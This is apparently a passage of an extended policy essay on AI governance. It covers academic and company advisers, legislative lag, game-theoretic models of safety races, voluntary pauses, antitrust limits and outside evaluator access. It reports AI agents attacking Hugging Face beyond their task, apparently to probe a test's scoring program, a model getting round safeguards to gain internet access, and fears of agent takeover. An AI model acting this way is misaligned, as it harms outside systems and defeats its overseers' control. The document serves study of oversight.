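Academics promote their own work as well. Of the research articles that university commenters cited, 40% came from their own institution, compared with 16% for businesses. Tran and colleagues' table therefore contradicts their discussion, where they write that businesses refer to their own research most often. But 64% of businesses' own articles had not yet passed peer review when they cited them, compared with 38% for universities.

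Even a well-documented comment on a proposed federal rule may not change the rule. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which agencies mentioned comments without altering the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies sometimes answer a comment mainly to protect the rule in court.

Academic advisers can have more effect when a government asks them for a specific piece of work. After his 2024 veto, Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for advice on regulating frontier models. Their draft received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and non-profits, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). California's 2025 law then drew on their recommendations. Advisers like these know the research and can compare companies'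 claims, but usually can't see unreleased models. They also have interests of their own. Li, for instance, had recently co-founded an AI company.

Chandar and Frazier's essay partly defends this kind of adviser. If specialists keep moving to what Chandar and Frazier call the "Silicon Tower", officials will have fewer people to consult who don't depend on a laboratory for their pay. Professors who stay in universities gain standing from their independence, so they aren't neutral about its value. But a labour economist who has never seen an unreleased model can teach an official much more about jobs than an engineer who has seen all of them but never studied employment.

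Government testers come closest to combining inside knowledge with a duty to the public. They can examine some models before release and tell ministers what they found. But they depend on companies for access and on ministers for money, so they have reasons not to offend either. They can also make the same mistakes they look for in others. LawAI (2026) reports that, in the weeks before a Washington briefing in August 2026, the AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all announced serious failures to contain AI agents.

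LawAI, a non-profit, organised that briefing with a centre at CSIS, a Washington research institute. A member of Congress gave the main speech. Such groups can explain an incident to legislators within weeks. They usually depend on donors, who choose which subjects to pay for. The CSIS centre is named after Romesh Wadhwani, a technology entrepreneur.

Officials in countries without a testing institute may find it easiest to learn from a yearly survey of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its authors are largely academics, and they summarise research without recommending policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists 18 companies among its reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 30 civil society organisations, among them India's software trade association. Company reviewers can correct mistakes about their own systems.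 Their companies also benefit if the report describes a risk cautiously, but readers can check the published evidence. The authors can't summarise findings that companies have kept secret, and a new model may appear before the next edition.

### Laws and model releases

Models change while legislators are still debating how to regulate them. The table compares two laws with OpenAI's main releases over the same periods.

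| Law | Proposed | In force | Main OpenAI models released in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT), GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 |

The EU took just over 39 months, during which OpenAI released a main model about every ten months. California took less than 12 months, but OpenAI was then releasing one roughly every ten weeks. California's legislators worked more than three times as fast as the EU's but still fell further behind, at least by this count. Version numbers are a poor measure of progress, since GPT-5.1 differed much less from GPT-5 than GPT-4 did from GPT-3.5.

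The delay did the most damage where the law relied on assumptions about the technology. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose, such as hiring or policing. ChatGPT has no single purpose, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. They also included a threshold based on the computing power used in training, and let the Commission change it without a new law. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Duties like these can stay relevant through many new models, unlike a list of dangerous features, which may be out of date when the law takes effect.

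Officials can move much faster when they already have the power to act. In 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which stayed offline for 18 days. The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to cooperate on safety and report malicious activity, according to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group. OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration was committed to AI dominance but was still willing to hold back two of the country's leading companies over security.

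Governments that act quickly on AI can consult fewer people. In *AI #175*, the blogger thezvi complained that officials could now order a model offline at 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding. His account is hostile, but nobody can consult universities, non-profits and the public in 90 minutes. An official in that position has to rely on whoever is already involved, most likely the company, one of its rivals or the government's own testers.

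### Whether officials should share researchers' priorities

Many AI safety researchers would like governments to put preventing catastrophe first and to act sooner. One reply is that governments may be doing their job when they rank their aims differently, because officials serve people who also want jobs, cheaper electricity and fair decisions from a bank's software. A researcher may know better than a voter how likely an accident is, but has no special authority over how much growth the voter should give up to avoid it.

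Broad consultation also turns up problems that specialists miss. *DOCKET* (2026) reports that in US rulemaking, industry comments mainly on cost, law firms on whether an agency has the legal power to act, and unions on safety, and that no single group raises every concern. Comments that language models wrote for the study agreed most with those from government and industry. Officials who replaced a consultation with a chatbot would save months but hear less from other groups.

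The political theorist Landemore wants to involve ordinary citizens directly, as she argues in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She is a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, whose members are usually chosen by lot, hear from experts and then make recommendations. Random selection avoids a fault of the Australian and Colombian consultations, which heard only from people who cared enough to write. But an assembly takes months, and its organisers choose the experts, so companies and academics would compete to brief it just as they compete to brief ministers.

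The case for slower public priorities is strongest when officials can correct a mistake later. If a hiring program treats applicants unfairly, a court or legislature can still compensate them and change the rules, but an engineered epidemic can't be remedied in this way. Voters also have the right to rank the aims, but they can be wrong about the risks. If ministers put growth ahead of preventing catastrophe because they think a dangerous model is ten years away, and a company is already using one internally, they are accepting a current risk that they think is distant.

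## Why the division makes safety commitments hard to coordinate

AI companies can agree on safety commitments without waiting for governments. Several of their leaders say they want to slow down, and a delay hurts each company less if its rivals delay too. But each company would gain by moving faster while the others wait, and university researchers and most government officials can rarely tell which company is doing so.

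### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to train a new model. A careful company tests for months and fixes the problems it finds, while a company that rushes skips most of this. The payoffs below are invented and stand for whatever the companies value, such as profit or influence. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
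|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A rushes | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 12 by rushing and 10 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 6 by rushing and 4 by taking care. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 6, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a company that fully trusts its rival to be careful still gains 2 by rushing.

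Suppose a company that is caught rushing loses F, perhaps through a fine or the departure of customers and staff, and the chance of being caught is p. Rushing then yields on average 12 − pF against a careful rival and 6 − pF against one that rushes, so care is better in both cases if pF is greater than 2. If F is 8, the chance of being caught has to exceed one in four.

Outside access matters because it raises p. Someone who reads only what a company publishes will rarely notice a skipped test, but an evaluator who can see training records and question staff might notice it often. A bigger penalty could in principle make up for poor detection, but a company can't lose more than it has. If the chance of detection were one in 20, F would have to exceed 40, more than three times the best payoff in the table.

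Companies also face the same choice again each time they train a new model. Suppose there is no fine, but both companies rush in every later round once either has caught the other rushing. If each values the next round at 90% of the present one, both have reason to stay careful as long as the chance of detection is above one in 18. If each values it at only 50%, the chance has to be above one in two. Leaders who expect AGI soon, and think the first company to build it will stay ahead for good, have little reason to care about later rounds, so short timelines make cooperation harder as well as more urgent.

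### When companies can trust each other

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products, but Askell and colleagues thought these reasons were weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complicated model is. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, just as faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as drivers.

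They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to numbers in the table: both companies gain a lot if both are careful (the 10), both suffer if both rush (the 6), a careful company loses little if its rival rushes (the 4), and a company that rushes alone gains little (the 12).

The fifth condition is trust, which starts to matter once the reward for rushing alone is small enough. Suppose that reward falls from 12 to 9. Each company now does best by doing what its rival does, so it should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. Outside evaluators can then help, even without penalties, by showing each company that the other is keeping its word.

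### A race with more teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

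Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, e measures the enmity between teams, and μ measures how much capability matters to winning relative to skipping precautions. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. But one time in n the team would have won anyway, and then it has made a disaster more likely without gaining anything. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or more enmity between them. They take more precautions when μ is larger, because capability then largely decides the race and a shortcut gains little.

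If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 1, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

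| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In all four races modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger increases when teams know about capabilities, which is the kind of information a leaderboard provides. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. Outside access could still help, because the result doesn't cover knowledge of a team's safety work and the model has no penalty for skimping on safety. An evaluator who reports whether a company completed its safety tests makes skimping easier to detect without telling rivals how capable the company's AI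 is.

Some of the paper's results reverse under other conditions. In the two rows with e = 0.5, teams that know only their own capability are more dangerous than teams that know everyone's. More competitors can also lower the risk. When e is 0.5, μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

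Askell and colleagues' argument depends on the assumption that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admit may not be true. A company that arrives later can learn from the leader's mistakes and use its discoveries, as OpenAI did with Google's transformer. If coming second is nearly as good as coming first, a company has less reason to skip tests to save a month.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Followers evidently catch up quickly, so a lead may not be worth much. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a small lead makes the leader drop its precautions. Companies' beliefs about the value of being first probably matter more than its true value, and companies behave as if that value were high.

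### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, several companies' agents reached outside systems without permission. These incidents can show how quickly information about a safety failure travels. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. An AI agent also reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

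The Hugging Face dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage, and Anthropic's from a July story by the Anadolu news agency.

| Date in 2026 | Incident | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's tests | Events |
| June 18 | Medicare portal | Event |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face | Event |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Public disclosure, by Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Hugging Face | OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible |
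| July 30 | Anthropic's tests | Public disclosure, by Anthropic |
| September 10 | Medicare portal | Notice to the Australian government |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Victims can raise the chance of detection without access to a laboratory, but only if they have good security staff and the intruder leaves clear signs. The Australian government learned about the Medicare incident after 84 days, during which its staff had no warning from the company to look for damage or a second visit.

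Earlier sharing of incidents might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's incidents began at least ten weeks before it, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's failures happened during cybersecurity tests. A warning to check that such tests couldn't reach real systems would have helped OpenAI without giving away anything Anthropic sells. The Medicare incident came 23 days before the attack, which would also have left time for a warning.

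Whether a duty to share breaches would have helped depends on when the companies noticed them. If Anthropic found its breaches only in July, sharing them would have come too late, and the remedy would have been closer monitoring inside the company. Knowing about a failure also doesn't always prevent the next one. OpenAI had all the details of the July attack, yet in September one of its models got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A rival with only a summary of the attack would probably have been no better protected.

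Companies also have a reason not to report incidents. Suppose a company loses R if it reports an incident and F if someone else uncovers it, which happens with probability p. Reporting is better for the company only if R is less than pF. If F is 8 and the chance of discovery is one in four, R must be below 2. A regulator who punishes reported incidents as harshly as hidden ones will therefore hear about few of them. Penalties for concealment have to be higher than those for reported incidents, and outsiders must have a fair chance of discovering hidden ones.

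OpenAI now favours a common system. A day after the September failure, it published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposes shared measurements and incident reporting protocols. Companies would find such protocols easier to accept than limits on training, because telling a rival about a fault in a test harms a company far less than giving up a month of progress.

### Separate pauses

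In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei gives another reason, which is that he thinks a pause made little sense when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

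In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A promise of this kind is a sensible strategy in the game shown in the first table, but it has no effect while nobody can verify what the others do. In July, employees of frontier laboratories called for slower development in an open letter.

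Then the companies began to pause some of their work. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training. Neither pause depended on the other company doing anything. Both followed incidents, so they are better evidence that companies fix faults than that they can agree to slow down.

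On September 12 Amodei argued that all frontier companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do enormous damage. He worried that such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed starting with evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and limits, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

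Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. If companies will delay a dangerous model for their own reasons, as Zuckerberg seems to think, the game in the first table is too pessimistic. But delaying one model doesn't show that a company would wait while a rival released a similar one.

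OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models later that month, after the failure that Lotz describes. It said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Donald Trump's government could have spread that burden by requiring every American company to pause, but on September 29 he vowed never to "stifle" AI. He signed the voluntary White House Accord with six technology companies the same day.

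### The November delay

Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from its data) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.

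A six-week pause is nearly half the length of a three-month lead. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But smaller experiments continued during the pause, which will make up for part of the lost time.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start, and that the company decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. In terms of the game, p is close to zero. But the post also contains some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public, and a false statement in a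 prospectus carries legal risk. The law that punishes companies for misleading investors about a delay happened to help people who worry about safety, who have no such law of their own.

Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later models more capable. He wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is imposing on itself about a fifth of the wait it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. The difference roughly indicates how much competition discourages a company that says it wants to go slower from doing so, though Amodei also presents the 14 days as an experiment that he may extend.

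The waiting rule would be difficult to check from outside because it exempts research on safety and alignment, much of which can also improve capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic's managers decide whether a project is exempt. To check their decision, an evaluator would have to read the project's plans and know enough about the subject to disagree.

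A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and relaxing those limits over time. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. To help set thresholds, it will publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

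Publishing perplexity figures is the risky kind of openness in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because perplexity measures capability. A rival that learned it was only slightly behind might be tempted to skip tests. The figures may reveal less than that, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' Chinese edition. They would also help to enforce an agreement to limit capability, because a regulator can't apply a limit without measuring capability. Whether publishing them is wise therefore depends on whether such an agreement follows. OpenAI didn't say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

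Amodei thinks that good behaviour can spread without penalties, in what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If taking care attracts staff worth more than 2 to a company, it becomes the better choice in the original table. Amodei is describing his own company's success, but the mechanism is believable because AI researchers are paid so much. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may mention the practice whether or not it influenced the decision. The mechanism also only encourages practices that candidates can see, so it will do more for published policies than for thorough testing that nobody hears about.

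Investors may not have regarded the delay as expensive either, since Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence, because an index was adding the company that day and Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed a delay a month earlier.

### When an agreement may be illegal

Companies might have slowed down together if they had been sure the law allowed it. American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering its purpose. Felstead warns that a joint pause could count as such an agreement. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damages, and individual states can sue even if the federal government does not.

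Safety might not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. American engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the law's basic policy. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not party to any sale.

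In a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and developers of similar models stop too. The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. A company that stops by itself makes no agreement and runs little risk. The risk is greatest if companies sign a contract with each other to pause, and lower if each signs separately with an auditor that runs the tests and calls the pauses.

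For a pause to work, companies have to commit themselves, notify one another, allow checks and accept consequences if they cheat. In the game, these steps supply p and F. They also help to prove that an agreement exists, so antitrust law may penalize the arrangement that would make care the better choice, while leaving separate, unverifiable pauses alone. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' Chinese edition.

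The suspicion behind the law is reasonable, because companies that want to save money by competing less have an incentive to describe this as safety. Each new model costs more to train than the last, and the journalist Reed Albergotti has argued that a slower pace would make the laboratories' route to profit easier for investors to understand. Jensen Huang opposes a slowdown, but he has a financial interest too, since his company, Nvidia, sells the chips.

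Congress could remove the legal problem by requiring companies to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Amodei's November proposals would do roughly this. They would also let states set stricter rules in most areas and leave companies liable for harm they cause through negligence, so the federal requirement wouldn't be the only constraint on a company. Lotz reports that demands for restrictions are growing in Washington, where the balance of power is about to change. No such requirement exists yet, so each company has to decide how long to wait without knowing what the others will do.

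### Rivalry between states

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than six to 12 months in most cases. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by his figures, American companies would lose their lead if they slowed down that much while Chinese companies didn't. He hopes to extend the lead by restricting chip exports, and he rejects a complete pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

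Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, expects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and thinks even two years would be far too few. Because this is much longer than any American lead, he thinks it probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.

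The two men disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of work would solve most of the problem, chip controls and a modest slowdown might be enough. If it would take ten years, no domestic law could slow AI development for long enough. Nobody has good evidence on how long it would take, and this matters more to the choice of policy than anything in the payoff tables.

States are in a worse position than companies to coordinate on safety. No court can fine China or the United States the way it can fine OpenAI, and inspectors are less likely to be able to work inside a rival country's laboratories than inside a domestic company. A state that breaks a safety commitment is therefore less likely to be caught and faces a smaller penalty, while its reward for rushing may be larger because governments care about military advantage as well as profit.

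### If companies and universities were one

Competition explains why companies rush better than their separation from universities does. If every frontier researcher held a university post and every professor could use a company's computers, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers, and the United States and China would still compete for advantage, so the payoffs of 12 and 4 would remain. Antitrust law would also still discourage the companies from making agreements with each other.

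Integration might reduce the reward for rushing. If companies published their methods as universities do, rivals would catch up sooner and being first would bring less profit. The 12 might fall to 9, and trust would begin to matter. However, careless developers would catch up too, and companies would invest less in research they couldn't keep to themselves. Academics also race to publish first, and those who fear losing to a rival have reasons to skip checks.

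The division between universities, companies and governments hinders coordination mainly by making safety commitments hard to verify. Outside researchers can't tell whether Anthropic's delay began in November, whether it follows its 14-day rule, or how OpenAI's tests compare with Google's. Companies know little more about one another. Giving outsiders access would make commitments easier to verify even if competition didn't ease.

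But moving those outsiders into the companies permanently would lose some of the benefit. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company, at several times her present pay, may notice a skipped test and decide it isn't worth mentioning. If she notices half of all shortcuts and reports half of those, then p, the chance that she reports a given shortcut, is one in four. With F at 8, a company would then be indifferent between rushing and taking care.

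## Arrangements meant to connect companies, researchers and governments

Outside evaluators who hope for company jobs have a reason to keep quiet, and professors with company posts and academics with company grants may also hesitate to criticise. A government tester has more reason to worry about losing access. What these people can learn and say depends largely on who can refuse them access, who pays them and who approves their reports.

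### Joint posts and leave

A professor who works part-time for a frontier laboratory can use its computers and see how it trains a model. She also picks up practical knowledge that isn't in published papers, and can teach her students whatever isn't confidential. Both employers have to agree, and each usually pays for its share of her time.

Joint posts do much less for outside scrutiny. If a researcher in a joint post learns at the company that a model hides its mistakes, her contract will normally forbid her to publish this without permission, even after she returns to the university full-time. She will know what to look for, but she will have to find the evidence again in a model that outsiders can use.

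It is hard to measure how much useful knowledge returns to universities this way, but there is better evidence of what students lose when professors leave. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, 2024) tracked AI professors who left for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. A temporary leave should do less damage, but a university granting one can't be sure the professor will return.

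### Company money in universities

Companies also give universities grants, cloud computing and free use of their models. A grant can pay for experiments that a university couldn't otherwise afford. But the company usually decides which proposals to support, and can decline to renew a grant.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) compares this funding with the tobacco industry's. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies paid for academic research that made them look responsible and helped them dispute the link between smoking and cancer. The paper argues that technology companies' funding can also improve their image, influence universities' decisions, steer what scientists study and identify sympathetic academics for the companies to promote. It doesn't claim that these companies do similar harm or that the academics they fund are dishonest. The Abdallas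 checked public records for computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. More than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

That count measures how common company money is, but not its effects. The comparison with tobacco is also inexact, because cigarette companies wanted to cast doubt on one finding, whereas many AI grants pay for technical work in which the company has no preferred answer.

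People who depend on a company sometimes publish work that embarrasses it. Timnit Gebru was working at Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini published their study of face-analysis programs, including Microsoft's. But in 2020 Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, while she said it had fired her.

Medicine offers stronger evidence that funding affects research conclusions. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely than other studies to reach conclusions favourable to the product. AI safety research has few experiments as standardised as drug trials, so a similar bias would be harder to detect. The choice of topic may matter more than such bias, because a company can serve its interests by funding only the questions it likes, without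 anyone distorting a result.

Funders can at least let someone else choose the recipients. In 2019 Amazon and the National Science Foundation each committed up to $10 million for research on fairness in AI. The foundation alone chose the winners, so applicants had little reason to please Amazon. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler still objected in *Nature* that the scheme lent Amazon the authority of public science, and he had a point, since Amazon helped choose the subject.

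### What companies share with one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund it. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities.

Outsiders can't see what the members share, so the agreement is hard to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed it before their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. If either company warned the other through the Forum that cybersecurity tests could reach real targets, the warning didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

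The Forum's members and several philanthropists have also put money into an AI Safety Fund to support independent researchers. It started with a little over $10 million, enough for about 33 studies at the $300,000 that one researcher gave as the cost of a neuroscience study of people working with AI.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, explained that tests of how a model behaves in difficult simulated situations involve so many choices that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone." Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than one of Anthropic's own leading models. Publishing that result was more than marketing, but the exchange was voluntary, and either company could decline to repeat it.

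### Testing by governments

In August 2024, the American AI safety institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's institute has tested models on similar terms. Taxpayers fund the testers, so companies can't cut their salaries, but they can refuse to provide a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both institutes and with private evaluators such as METR. It said outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the versions it was considering for release.

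These tests have made products safer. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a program that uses a web browser and other tools for a customer. By combining them with another technique, an attacker could have taken control of a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and some of them led to changes.

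Testers can be useful in this way because the company shares their aim. A flaw that lets criminals take over a customer's account is bad for business. Government testers have less influence when their advice would delay a profitable product. Google gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025, according to *Time*. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with several months for GPT-4.

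The institutes can't order a company to wait, but their governments sometimes can, as the American export controls on Anthropic's models showed. A company may cooperate with testers partly to avoid such orders.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Most government testing examines a model. After the Hugging Face attack, outsiders also needed to know what had happened inside OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they tried to find out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits. They spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had first allowed two days and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

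The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If the three investigators had divided these up and read for eight hours a day, the six days would have allowed about seven seconds for each item. They handed much of the reading to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that these agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

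The investigators still improved the public account of the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. If a company tries to prevent such attacks by hiding only the solutions, the scoring program remains a target. The investigators also stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

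OpenAI invited the investigators, so it could have kept them out. METR has since proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. An American airline can't refuse an outside investigation after a crash, because the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena its records.

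Earlier outside work had not been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face either. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, along with the text those models write while reasoning. According to The Decoder's account of METR's proposal, the report documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major companies. METR published the report in May, about two months before the attack.

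### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The case for working inside the company is that some dangers appear before there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months, and the risk depends partly on whether its monitoring covers that use. Apollo Research is an evaluator that wanted this kind of access, so it isn't neutral, but a tester who sees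 only the final version can't check any of these things.

Anthropic announced in October that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had begun work. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. At the lowest level, an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs permission to publish. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR's publication rights are similar to those at the middle level.

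OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The table compares four of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Outside team | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions that it may dispute in public |
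| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Findings about released models only, subject to redactions |

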